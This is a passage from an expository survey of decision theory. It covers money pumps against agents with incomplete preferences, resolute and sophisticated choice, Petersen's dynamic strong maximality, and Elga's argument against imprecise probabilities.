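Thornley proposes a policy that doesn't depend on having a good plan. An agent following it never picks an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. At the second node of the souring tree, the owner has already turned down A, so she may not take A−, whatever she intended. The policy also gives her more freedom than plan as default does. If the dealer's last offer were a painting that she couldn't rank against the egg or the album, she could accept or refuse it, while plan as default would hold her to her plan. But the policy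 considers only options she has already turned down, so it doesn't by itself stop her from keeping the egg at the first node of the sweetening tree. To avoid that, she also has to look ahead to A+.

A policy based on past options could conflict with the agent's present preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the trades in advance, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. Because it looked ahead, it wouldn't have turned down X if it preferred X to both Y and Z. The policy could make it act against a preference only by ruling out the option it prefers, say Y. But the policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent would then prefer X to Z as well, so it wouldn't have turned down X.

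### When neither first move is safe

In the souring tree, the owner could also protect herself by never giving up the egg. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this, because giving up the egg can't lead to anything she prefers to it and might lead to A−. Such caution works only if some first move is safe. In the dual-souring tree, which he credits to the economist Peter Hammond, both first moves lead to a later choice that can go wrong.

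A is the egg, B is the album, and A− and B− are the same items minus a dollar. The agent in this example has a gap between each version of the egg and each version of the album. She owns neither item yet and has to go to one of two dealers. The first offers A or B−, and the second offers B or A−. At the first dealer, she may pick B− although she could have had B from the second. At the second, she may pick A− although she could have had A from the first. She can't escape this risk by avoiding one dealer, because she would then have to go to the other.

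Plan as default handles this tree the same way as the others. Her two undominated plans are to get A from the first dealer and to get B from the second. If she adopts the first plan, A is her default when she reaches that dealer, and she takes it because she doesn't prefer B− to A. If she adopts the second, she takes B for the same reason.

Holding as default gives no definite answer, because the tree doesn't specify what she holds when she makes her second choice. Suppose the first dealer hands her B− and lets her exchange it for A, while the second hands her A− and lets her exchange it for B. She keeps what she is handed, so she loses a dollar whichever dealer she visits. If the first dealer hands her A and offers B− in exchange, and the second hands her B and offers A−, she loses nothing. Her options and their outcomes are the same in both versions.

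The single-souring and dual-souring trees are both non-forcing pumps. Gustafsson's forcing pump, the precaution money pump, works even on cautious agents, though he grants that plan as default would block his argument if rationality required agents to follow it.

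## How do myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents differ when options cannot be compared?

A sophisticated agent avoids trouble by predicting its later choices, but a preferential gap can make those choices unpredictable. In the souring tree, the owner can keep her egg (A) or swap it for the album (B), and after a swap she can trade the album and a dollar to get the egg back (A−). If she preferred A− to B, she would foresee both swaps, compare A with A−, and keep the egg. If she preferred B to A−, she would foresee stopping at the album and compare A with B. But she has a gap between A− and B, so neither choice would be irrational at the second node, and she can't use ordinary backward induction, which requires one predicted choice at each later node.

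A myopic owner doesn't try to make the prediction, and a naive owner plans without it. The naive owner may set out to get the album and keep it, which is an undominated plan, but she doesn't hold herself to it. At the second node she judges the remaining plans afresh, finds A− as acceptable as B, and may take A−.

She could try to restore the prediction by assuming that her past choices were rational, a version of what game theorists call forward induction. She would reason that giving up the egg made sense only if she was going to keep the album, and so she would keep it. Gustafsson rejects this because game theorists use the assumption to predict what other players will do next, whereas at the second node the owner has no later choices to predict. She can no longer have the egg for free, whatever she picks, so he treats that loss as a sunk cost.

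### Precautionary backward induction

Gustafsson instead has the agent take into account every later choice it might rationally make. Call an outcome of an option allowed if the agent can reach it by taking that option and then never choosing irrationally. Under precautionary backward induction, it is irrational to choose X over Y if:

- the agent likes some allowed outcome of X less than some allowed outcome of Y, and
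- it likes no allowed outcome of Y less than any allowed outcome of X.

In the souring tree, the allowed outcomes of swapping are A− and B, and the only allowed outcome of keeping the egg is A. Swapping is irrational because the owner prefers A to A− and prefers neither A− nor B to A. In the sweetening tree, the dealer would return the egg with an extra dollar, so swapping can lead to A+ or B. The same rule makes keeping the egg irrational, because she prefers A+ to A and doesn't prefer A to either A+ or B. She therefore swaps and ends up with A+ or B.

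Gustafsson also argues for caution in the souring tree, starting from the whole sequence of choices. Ending with A− after turning down A is irrational, and he holds that a sequence can be irrational only if some choice in it is, provided the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. The second choice can't be irrational, because by separability only A− and B matter there, and she doesn't prefer B to A−. So if she makes both swaps, the first was irrational. But whether her first choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does afterwards, so giving up the egg is irrational even if she then keeps the album.

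Gustafsson considers Rabinowicz's objection to inferring that a single choice is irrational because the sequence is. Suppose the owner is undecided between two rankings. One puts B above A and A above A−. The other puts A above A− and A− above B. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−. But making both swaps leaves the owner with A− instead of A, which is worse on both rankings. So the sequence could be irrational without either choice being irrational. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence alone would not guide the agent at any particular moment, since the agent can make only one choice at a time.

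### The precaution money pump

The precaution money pump exploits this caution. Suppose the owner has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album. A dealer tells her in advance that he will make up to four offers and leave as soon as she accepts one. A−− is the egg minus two dollars, and B− is the album minus a dollar.

| Node | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
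| 1 | A−: she pays a dollar and keeps the egg | Node 2 |
| 2 | A−−: she pays two dollars and keeps the egg | Node 3 |
| 3 | B: she swaps the egg for the album | Node 4 |
| 4 | B−: she swaps the egg and a dollar for the album | A: she keeps the egg |

She could refuse everything and keep the egg for free. Precautionary backward induction has her pay at once:

- **Node 4.** She has a gap between A and B−, so she might rationally end with either.
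- **Node 3.** Accepting gives her B. Refusing might leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and can't get her anything she prefers to B. She has to accept.
- **Node 2.** Accepting gives her A−−, and refusing leads to B. She has a gap between them, so she might do either.
- **Node 1.** Accepting gives her A−. Refusing might leave her with A−−, which is worse, and can't get her anything she prefers to A−. She has to accept.

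The owner ends with A−, and the dealer gets a dollar without risking the album. If small differences in money don't make her options comparable, Gustafsson can add an earlier choice, in which the owner either pays a large sum to be rid of the dealer or faces a long series of such pumps.

This reasoning seems to require the owner to trust her own rationality even at nodes that she could reach only by choosing irrationally. That would be a weakness, because someone who has just made a mistake has some reason to expect another. Gustafsson removes the assumption with a series of proofs by contradiction:

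1. Suppose she could reach all four nodes without an irrational choice. Then she would still trust herself at all of them, and the reasoning above makes it irrational to refuse at node 3. She couldn't reach node 4 rationally after all.
2. Suppose she could rationally reach node 3 but not node 4. Then she would accept B at node 3, and the reasoning for nodes 2 and 1 makes it irrational to refuse at node 1. She couldn't reach node 3 rationally either.
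3. Suppose she could rationally reach node 2 but not node 3. Then she would have to accept A−− at node 2. But at node 1 she prefers A− to A−−, so refusing there is irrational.

She therefore can't rationally refuse even the first offer.

Less sophisticated agents don't pay this dollar. At nodes 1 and 2, a myopic owner compares keeping her egg with paying to keep it, and refuses to pay. A naive owner also refuses, because no undominated plan includes paying for the egg. Both are at risk only at node 4, where they might trade the egg and a dollar for an album they could have had one offer earlier for the egg alone. The cautious owner pays at node 1 because she can't rule out choosing badly later.

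### Running the plan through the same tree

The tree has five plans, one for each outcome. Two are undominated. One is to refuse all four offers, which leads to A. The other is to refuse twice and then take the album, which leads to B.

Suppose the owner adopts the plan of refusing everything and treats it as her default. At node 1 she prefers A, the result of her plan, to A−, and at node 2 she prefers it to A−−. She doesn't prefer B to A at node 3, or B− to A at node 4, so she keeps to the plan and ends with the egg and all her money. The default affects her choices only at nodes 3 and 4, because at nodes 1 and 2 her preferences already favor the plan. If she had adopted the other undominated plan, she would have ended with the album, also without paying.

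The default also changes what she can predict. If she will keep to her plan at node 4, refusing at node 3 leads to A with no risk of B−. She no longer takes the album at node 3 out of caution, so refusing at node 2 also leads to A. At node 1 she is then choosing between A and A−, so she has no reason to pay.

This answers Gustafsson's argument only if leaving the plan would be irrational. He counts an outcome as allowed if the agent could reach it without irrationality, however unlikely that is. If the owner keeps to her plan merely out of habit, B− is still an allowed outcome at node 4, and by his reasoning she must still be cautious at node 3. He says his argument for caution makes no assumptions about what the agent expects to do, so it applies even if she is certain she would refuse at node 4.

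That standard is demanding, because an owner who is rightly certain of her habit would pay a dollar to avoid something that isn't going to happen. Gustafsson traces the conservative approach to Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). On his reading, Rabinowicz stresses that an agent, like this owner, can rationally expect to follow its plan at later nodes, whether or not it would be irrational to break it.

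### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice by what happens when an agent adopts a plan. Under the Conservative Approach, the agent treats the plan as the default, and under the Counter-Preferential Approach, it follows the plan even against its preferences. Under the Revision Approach, the agent changes its preferences so that it prefers following the plan. The Constraint Approach makes the agent unable to deviate, as when Odysseus has himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson thinks this amounts to adding an option to the decision tree. Under the Second-Order Approach, the agent's ordinary preferences stay the same, but a higher-order preference for steadfastness motivates it to follow the plan. Under the Fine-Grained Approach, the agent cares about whether it keeps to its plan, so "B after keeping to the plan" and "B after breaking it" count as different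 outcomes.

Conservative and counter-preferential agents act differently when they come to prefer something other than what they planned. Suppose the owner plans to refuse all four offers, but by node 3 she has come to love the album and now prefers B to A. A conservative owner may swap, while a counter-preferential owner keeps the egg. Gustafsson argues that keeping the egg is irrational because her preferences are supposed to take in everything she cares about, so nothing could justify acting against them. Defenders of counter-preferential choice answer that following the plan may still be better for her than never having adopted it. He replies that this comparison matters when she adopts the plan, but at the later node the alternative is to deviate, which she prefers.

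A conservative agent never faces this objection, because its plan settles only choices that its preferences leave open. Gustafsson objects instead that a past plan gives the agent no reason to refuse B− at node 4. The approach also does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences, which can reach a node where it strictly prefers to abandon any plan that would have saved it.

### Wise choice and the splitting of ties

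Rabinowicz argues that sophisticated and resolute choice conflict only because each makes an assumption that an agent can do without. Sophisticated choice assumes that the agent's preferences at a node do not depend on its past, including any plans it has made (separability). Resolute choice assumes that a sequence of choices can be reduced to normal form, meaning a single choice among complete plans at the start. He drops both assumptions and calls the result wise choice.

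A wise agent, as Rabinowicz describes it in *Money Pump with Foresight*, starts with all the plans that are possible in theory. It asks whether it would carry out each plan if it adopted it, and treats the plan as feasible only if it would. It then picks an acceptable outcome from those the feasible plans lead to, and adopts a plan that leads to it. Like a sophisticated agent, a wise agent predicts its own behavior, but its predictions depend on which plan it adopts, since adopting a plan may influence what it does later.

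The recommendation of wise choice in the precaution tree therefore depends on how the owner chooses when she has no preference. If she keeps to her plans unless she prefers to leave them, refusing all four offers is a feasible plan, and she can keep the egg for free. If even she can't predict how she will choose between options she can't compare, the only plan she can be sure of carrying out is to accept the first offer, because that plan ends after one step. She then pays the dollar, as the cautious owner does.

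Rabinowicz regards the ability to keep to a plan as a form of self-control, which varies between people and can be trained. He thinks it is desirable but denies that rationality requires it, because whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values at the time. He compares an agent over time to a married couple who own everything jointly and can each trade alone. Suppose the wife ranks y above x and x above z, while her husband ranks z above y. A dealer could get the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x, charging a fee each time. The couple would lose money although each acted rationally. On this view, the owner who pays a dollar at node 1 may lack self-control without being irrational.

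An agent using wise choice still needs a way to reason backwards through choices where it is indifferent between options or has a preferential gap. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes a splitting procedure that Rabinowicz proposed for this. At such a choice, the agent splits the problem into separate cases, one for each option it might pick. It solves each case by ordinary backward induction, splitting again if it meets another such choice, and then chooses among the solutions.

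In the souring tree, the owner splits the problem at the second node:

- If she would pick A− there, the first choice is between A and A−, so she keeps the egg.
- If she would pick B there, the first choice is between A and B. This is another gap, so both are solutions.

Her solutions are A and B, and no longer include A−. In the precaution tree, the same procedure gives the solutions A, B and A−. She prefers A to A−, so she again chooses between A and B.

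Precaution and splitting are two ways of handling uncertainty about later picks. A cautious agent guards against every pick it might rationally make, while an agent that splits the problem into cases chooses the case it likes best and then has to act as that case assumes. To keep the egg in the precaution tree, the owner has to choose the case in which she refuses at node 4, and then actually refuse there. She can count on refusing if she needs a positive reason to leave her plan, because a preferential gap doesn't give her one.

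### Where splitting fails

Splitting can fail if the agent's preferences aren't transitive. Instead of transitivity, Petersen assumes Suzumura consistency, which rules out cycles that contain a strict preference. Filling in an agent's missing preferences can produce a complete, transitive ranking if and only if the agent meets this condition.

An agent with incomplete preferences can be indifferent between a landscape and a still life, prefer a portrait to the still life, and be unable to compare the portrait with the landscape. If it may choose any option to which it strictly prefers no other, it may take the landscape. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a stricter rule, strong maximality. The agent first discards every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then discards any remaining option that it likes exactly as much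 as a discarded one. In this example, it discards the still life because it prefers the portrait, then discards the landscape because it likes it exactly as much as the still life, and so takes the portrait. Bradley shows that this rule always leaves something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

The same choice can be spread over two nodes. The agent can take the landscape at once, or go on to a second node and choose between the still life and the portrait. Working backwards, it predicts that it would take the portrait at the second node, so it rules out the still life. At the first node it compares the landscape with the portrait, finds a gap, and counts both as solutions. It may therefore take the landscape. Strong maximality forbids this in a choice among all three pictures, but only because of the still life, which the agent has already ruled out.

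Petersen's fourth proposition generalizes this point. A Suzumura-consistent agent that uses splitting with strong maximality can still incur a sure loss or miss a gain, because backward induction compares options only locally.

The problem doesn't arise for the egg's owner, whose preferences are transitive. If an agent with transitive preferences liked the landscape exactly as much as the still life, it would have to prefer the portrait to both. Transitivity makes splitting safe in a finite tree without chance nodes. The agent can't prefer any option at a node on the way to an undominated outcome to that outcome, so at least one of the cases leads there. When the agent compares its solutions at the end, it rejects each dominated one because it prefers an undominated one.

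### Dynamic strong maximality

Petersen's own rule, dynamic strong maximality, also works without transitivity. A plan is acceptable at a node if it meets two conditions:

- It passes strong maximality among the plans available at that node.
- No other plan that passes there was more choiceworthy than it at an earlier node.

The second condition must depend on more than how the two plans compare. At the second node of the souring tree, both A− and B pass strong maximality, and the owner has a gap between them. But at the first node, the plan leading to A− was unacceptable because she preferred A, while the plan leading to B was acceptable. B was in this sense more choiceworthy, so she has to keep the album at the second node.

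Like the conservative approach, the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, because its second condition only breaks ties among plans that already satisfy the first. Petersen also has an article on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, listed as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

His results for the different kinds of agent mostly assume Suzumura consistency. They also assume that the agent has a single probability function, so any gaps in its preferences come from its values, not its beliefs.

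The first proposition in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that, in trees without uncertainty, a myopic agent that applies ordinary strong maximality at each node can't be the victim of a forcing money pump. To force the agent through the whole pump, a dealer would need it to have a strict preference at every step, and Suzumura consistency rules out the resulting cycle. This doesn't conflict with Gustafsson's pump, which relies on the owner's caution about later nodes to force her choice. A myopic agent can still end up with a loss without being forced, by choosing between options it can't compare, as at node 4 of the precaution tree.

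Naive agents do better if they use dynamic strong maximality. Under the second proposition, in a known tree without uncertainty, a plan is acceptable at a later node if and only if it was acceptable at the start. This is stronger than dynamic consistency because it also prevents a plan that was unacceptable at the start from becoming acceptable later, as happened with the clarinettist. A naive agent can therefore reconsider at every node and still reach only outcomes that were acceptable at the start.

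The third proposition extends this to trees with chance nodes, under three assumptions:

- The agent evaluates a plan at a chance node by weighting its possible continuations by their probabilities.
- The agent's preferences between plans stay the same from node to node.
- The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

The last assumption fails if, for example, someone decides what to put in a box by predicting what the agent will do after seeing the contents.

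Sophisticated agents don't need that last assumption. The fifth proposition is that if an agent uses dynamic strong maximality in a tree without uncertainty, backward induction with splitting leads to an outcome that passes strong maximality in the tree as a whole. The sixth, which keeps the other two assumptions, is that under uncertainty, a plan is acceptable at a later node if and only if it was acceptable earlier, even if the probability of an event depends on the agent's later plans. There is no separate proposition for resolute agents, because the result is immediate for them.

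### What the agent has to remember

Plan as default and Petersen's dynamic strong maximality often lead to the same outcomes. But plan as default requires the agent to remember which plan it adopted, while dynamic strong maximality requires it to remember which better plans it passed up, even if it never adopted a plan.

The difference matters if the owner reaches the second node of the souring tree still intending to swap twice. Plan as default then has her take A−. Under dynamic strong maximality, her intention is irrelevant, and she keeps the album because she had a plan better than the one that leads to A− but none better than the one that leads to B. Petersen's rule therefore stops some bad plans that plan as default would have her complete.

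Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, also leaves her freer than plan as default does after a good start. Suppose she has refused the first two offers in the precaution tree, planning to keep the egg. At node 3, Petersen's rule lets her change her mind and take the album, because both plans were acceptable from the beginning. Plan as default requires her to keep the egg. If she refuses the album at node 3, both rules have her keep the egg at node 4, but for different reasons. Plan as default has her keep it because that was her plan. Under Petersen's rule, she keeps it because B− is unacceptable when she could have had B.

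Like plan as default, Petersen's dynamic strong maximality conflicts with separability if rationality requires agents to follow it, because what the owner should do at a node then depends on outcomes she can no longer reach. An agent that forgets its plan but knows the shape of the decision tree could still follow dynamic strong maximality, whereas one that remembers its plan but not the options it turned down could follow only plan as default.

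The table lists the possible outcomes for the egg's owner under each rule. Her preferences are transitive and she knows each tree in advance. In the dual-souring tree, she starts with neither item and chooses between a dealer who offers A or B− and one who offers B or A−. The outcomes to avoid are A−, B− and, in the sweetening tree, A.

| Rule | Souring | Sweetening | Dual-souring | Precaution | What she must remember |
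|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ | A, B, A− or B− | A, B or B− | Nothing |
| Naive choice | A, B or A− | A+ or B | A, B, A− or B− | A, B or B− | Nothing |
| Precautionary backward induction | A | A+ or B | A, B, A− or B− | A− | Nothing |
| Backward induction with splitting | A or B | A+ or B | A or B | A or B | The solution she chose |
| Plan as default or counter-preferential choice, from an undominated plan | A or B | A+ or B | A or B | A or B | The plan she adopted |
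| Dynamic strong maximality | A or B | A+ or B | A or B | A or B | The better plans she passed up |

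## Can a plan keep an agent with imprecise probabilities from passing up a sure gain?

A plan can keep such an agent from passing up a sure gain if the plan is undominated, the agent adopts it before the first choice, and the agent's preferences don't change along the way. The standard test is a pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think such evidence supports only a range of probabilities for the next object being toothpaste, perhaps 0.1 to 0.8. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent always has one precise probability, because there is no acceptable rule for how an agent with a range should bet.

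### Two bets and four plans

Sally, a character of Elga's, cares only about money and values every dollar equally. A bookie will offer her two bets on H, the proposition that it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

She knows that she will get both offers and will learn nothing about H between them. Her probability p for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A has an expected value of −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p, which ranges from −5 to 12.5. Bet B has an expected value of 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10, which ranges from −7.5 to 10. Declining a bet is worth 0, which lies inside both ranges, so she has a preferential gap between each bet and declining it.

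If inaction is her default and she judges each bet by itself, she declines A and then B. She ends with nothing, although taking both bets would have paid her $5 whatever the weather.

| Plan | If H | If not H | Expected value | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $5 | $5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A only | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25p | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
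| Neither | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Both" beats "neither" under every p. "A only" is the best plan if p is below 0.4, "both" is best between 0.4 and 0.6, and "B only" is best above 0.6. Those three plans are therefore undominated, and Sally can adopt any of them. With her plan as the default, she never ends at "neither":

- If she plans to take both, she takes A. At the second offer, stopping with A alone doesn't beat a certain $5 under every p, so she takes B too.
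- If she plans to take only A, she takes it and then declines B, because $5 doesn't beat A alone under every p.
- If she plans to take only B, she declines A. At the second offer, declining doesn't beat B under every p, so she takes B.

The earlier proof that an agent never leaves an undominated plan assumed that each plan leads to one certain outcome. The proof also applies here because Sally learns nothing about H before her last choice, so each plan leads to one fixed gamble.

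Looking ahead doesn't help when inaction is the default, just as it didn't help when holding was the default. Sally would accept A because she prefers taking both bets to taking neither, but when the bookie offers B, declining is again her default. She doesn't prefer taking B, so she declines it and is left with only A, which could lose her $10.

### Is refusing both bets irrational?

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in Sally's position accepts at least one bet. An agent with a precise probability always does, because it declines A only if p is at least 0.6 and declines B only if p is at most 0.4. But many rules for imprecise probabilities let an agent choose any option that is best under some p in its range, and these rules let Sally refuse both bets, which Elga finds absurd. He admits he has no further argument for the premise, and asks readers to picture someone who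 knows all this and still refuses both bets.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that the premise needs an argument. It doesn't follow from the principle that one should never choose an option if another on the menu is sure to be better, because Sally never has a menu with both "both" and "neither" on it. She first chooses whether to take A, and only later whether to take B. Making a plan lets her compare "both" with "neither", but the comparison constrains her second choice only if she has some reason to keep to the plan.

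Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, describes their standard as requiring that a decision rule never oblige an agent to take a sure loss, though it may permit one. He counts refusing both bets as a sure loss. The permissive rules pass this test because Sally may refuse both bets but never has to. The distinction between obliging and permitting a sure loss resembles the one between forcing and non-forcing money pumps. Inaction as default, applied bet by bet, fails even this weaker test because it requires her to refuse both.

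Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, agrees with Elga that refusing both bets is irrational in the everyday sense, something no sensible person would do. If she is right, a defender of imprecise probabilities has to explain why refusing both is irrational, and pointing out that Sally was free to choose better isn't enough.

### Rules that determine every choice

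Sally could avoid refusing both bets by following a rule that settles every choice. Under the midpoint rule, she would bet as if p were 0.45, the middle of her range, so she would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Elga objects that if her evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is strange for it to support an exact price. He later accepted a further criticism from Sarah Moss, who showed that an agent using the midpoint rule sometimes bets in ways that no rational agent with precise probabilities would.

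Maximin, the rule behind Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, ranks each option by its lowest expected value. Elga's paper listed it among the rules that can permit refusing both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdraws that claim, which Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had shown to be wrong. If Sally follows maximin and knows that she will keep following it, she can reason backwards:

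- After accepting A, taking B guarantees 5, while declining it could be worth as little as −5. She would take B.
- After declining A, taking B could be worth as little as −7.5, while declining it is worth 0. She would decline B.
- So accepting A leads to 5 and declining A leads to 0. She accepts A, and then B.

Elga's remaining complaint about maximin is that it sometimes has an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

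Chandler proves that maximin keeps an agent from passing up the sure gain, whatever her range of probabilities, provided she knows what those probabilities are. She must also be certain that she will choose rationally at the second offer, that her probabilities for H won't change and that she will remember her first choice. If the lowest p in her range is above 0.4, she would take B after declining A, because B's lowest expected value is positive. If the lowest p is 0.4 or less, the lowest expected value of declining A is at most 0, while that of accepting A is at least 5, so she accepts A.

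Chandler also proves that the same conditions don't stop an agent who follows the unanimity rule from passing up the sure gain. That rule leaves B optional whatever Sally did first, so she may think she is equally likely to take B whether or not she accepts A. Accepting A then changes her expected winnings by 15 − 25p, which is negative if p is above 0.6. She may therefore decline A, and after that she may decline B. Plan as default uses unanimity preference, so it can't use maximin's solution, and the plan itself has to rule out declining B after she has declined A.

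Mahtani rejects the maximin solution because it requires Sally to predict her own choices. Someone with a precise probability of 0.5 for H reliably buys a bet that pays $1 if H is true when it costs less than 50 cents, and reliably refuses it when it costs more. Someone whose probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 may buy the bet on a whim at any price between 10 and 80 cents, and could as easily have refused with the same evidence and preferences. Taking B after declining A risks $10 to get back $25, or 40 cents on the dollar, which is well inside that range. If imprecise probabilities typically go with unstable betting, Sally can't predict whether she will take B.

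She doesn't need that prediction to choose an undominated plan, since she only has to compare plans. An observer may not be able to guess which of the three she will adopt. But if she reliably keeps to her plans, the observer can still predict that she won't end with "neither".

### NARROW, PLAN and SEQUENCE

Elga wants a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves B optional when it is the only bet on offer. He considers three candidates, which he calls NARROW, PLAN and SEQUENCE.

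Under NARROW, acting on a range of probabilities shrinks the range. If Sally declines A, she drops every probability under which declining was a mistake. That leaves 0.6 to 0.8, and since B is then worth at least 5, she takes it. Elga objects that her opinion would change without new evidence. Suppose her probability of rain is vague enough that she may wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. Under NARROW, putting on the poncho would make her confident of rain, and putting on the jacket of dry weather, even though her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

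Mahtani adds an objection based on unstable betting. A bookie offers someone two bets that each pay $1 if H is true, one for 50 cents and one for 51, and she buys both. The betting slips blow away, and five minutes later he offers the same bets again. Under NARROW, she must now buy the 50-cent bet, because every probability for H left in her range is at least 0.51. Mahtani thinks the bettor could reasonably refuse both this time.

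Under PLAN, a rational agent with imprecise probabilities forms a plan whenever it acts. The plan requires the agent's later actions to cohere with what it has just done, and the agent carries it out if nothing unforeseen happens. If Sally declined A, she would plan to take B and then do so. Her beliefs about rain would not change. Elga credits the idea to Tom Dougherty, who described it without endorsing it.

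Like plan as default, PLAN lets an earlier plan determine a choice that preferences leave open. But the two rules differ in when the plan begins and how far it binds:

- If Sally declines A without any plan, or while planning to refuse both bets, PLAN still requires her to form a plan to take B. Plan as default gives her no such protection.
- If she accepts A while planning to take B too, declining B would still cohere with what she has done, so PLAN seems to let her change her mind. Plan as default has her take B.
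- If the bookie unexpectedly offers a third bet that she can't rank against the rest of her plan, PLAN no longer requires her to follow through. Plan as default does.

Elga's objection to PLAN also applies to plan as default if rationality requires the agent to follow it. He compares two situations. In the first, Sally has declined A and the bookie now offers her B. In the second, the bookie only ever offers her B. Taking or declining B has the same possible payoffs in both situations. Her beliefs about rain are also the same, and she cares only about money. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in the first situation while leaving it optional in the second.

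A defender of PLAN could answer that declining B would break Sally's plan only in the first situation. Elga asks whether Sally minds breaking plans. If she does, she cares about something besides money, and the example has changed. If she doesn't, he finds "Don't break plans!" no more plausible as a rule of rationality than "Don't break mirrors!" He acknowledges that defenders of resolute choice disagree, and their wider dispute is about whether past plans give reasons at all.

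A maximin agent takes B after accepting A but refuses it when it is offered alone. Mahtani defends this difference on the grounds that B guarantees a total of $5 in the first case and is a risky bet in the second. Plan as default can't use a similar defense, because under unanimity Sally compares expected values under each p separately. B always adds 25p − 10, whether she has accepted A, declined it or never been offered it, so the only relevant difference between these cases is her plan.

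If Sally keeps to her plan merely out of habit, neither Elga's objection nor the conflict with separability arises. But Elga's premise is that refusing both bets is irrational, and her habit wouldn't make it so.

Under SEQUENCE, Sally may decline A and may decline B, but declining one after the other is irrational, so her second choice isn't criticized directly. Elga replies that what rationality requires of her still depends on the past, because she fails to be perfectly rational if she declines B after declining A, but not if B was the only offer. The errata correct this passage, which had the two situations reversed.

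Mahtani considers PLAN and SEQUENCE the serious contenders. Both can allow unstable betting in general while ruling it out for Elga's two bets. Under PLAN, for instance, rationality might require Sally to plan for a pair of bets she knows are coming, but not for the chance that betting slips will blow away. Mahtani leaves open whether either proposal can overcome the Sally objection.

Elga's own conclusion also has a problem. If rational people have precise probabilities and therefore bet in a stable way, then nearly everyone is irrational, since nearly everyone's betting is sometimes unstable. Elga could reply that people merely fall short of an ideal, but Mahtani points out that this wouldn't explain why ordinary people, despite their unstable betting, would still not refuse both bets.

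### More recent replies

Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) hold in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that precise probabilities are sufficient but not necessary for avoiding a planned sequence of bets that is bound to lose. They also report that in simulated betting on coins of unknown bias, the best agent with precise probabilities did at least as well as any other agent tested. This is a practical reason to favor precise probabilities, but those agents learned from thousands of tosses, while Sally learns nothing between her bets.

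In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post named after Elga's paper, Grilo (2026) defends Elga's conclusion. In the comments, Michael St Jules replies that Sally should accept A as a precaution. Accepting it rules out "neither", while declining it risks that result unless she can guarantee that she will take B. Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction gives the same answer and doesn't require her to keep to a plan. But it rules out "B only", an undominated plan, or "A only" if the bookie offers B first. Plan as default leaves all three plans open in either order.

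Another commenter, Evan, argues in the same thread that Sally should treat the problem as one choice among four plans and rule out "neither". He adds that a rational person doesn't change her mind without new information. His argument depends mainly on this second step, because Sally's preferences alone would let her change her mind at the second offer. Plan as default makes that step an explicit rule.

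Rohan Sud (2014) had earlier proposed a forward-looking rule under which Sally also accepts A, because declining it could start a bad sequence. Seamus Bradley notes that this rule still fails in a problem from Peter Hammond where either first step could start a bad sequence, as in the dual-souring tree. Bradley also discusses Moss's proposal, in which the agent identifies with one probability function from its set and rarely switches, and Susanna Rinard's, in which a sequence is definitely impermissible if every function in the set rules it out. Both proposals exclude "neither", because no single p supports it.

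Bradley's counterexample to all three proposals uses an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw a marble, put it back and draw again. Before either draw, the agent chooses between $1 bets on "red" and on "blue" for the first draw, and between $1 bets on "not red" and on "not blue" for the second. Many people choose "red" and then "not red", because they know the chances of winning those bets. Bradley thinks a theory of imprecise probabilities should permit this, since such choices are part of the motivation for the theory. None of the three proposals allows this pair of choices as a settled preference.

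Plan as default permits the popular plan, "red, then not red". Let b be the chance of blue, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The popular plan is worth 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. "Red, then not blue" is worth 4/3 − b, which is better only if b is below 1/3. "Blue, then not red" is worth b + 2/3, which is better only if b is above 1/3. "Blue, then not blue" is also worth 1. No other plan is better for every value of b, so the agent can adopt the popular plan and keep to it.

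A small change in the prizes can remove this permission, though. If the prize for blue on the first draw rises by a cent, "blue, then not blue" is worth 1 + 0.01b, which is more than 1 unless b is 0. The popular plan would then be dominated if the agent knew that the urn contained at least one blue marble.

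## Does an adopted plan remain acceptable when new information arrives?

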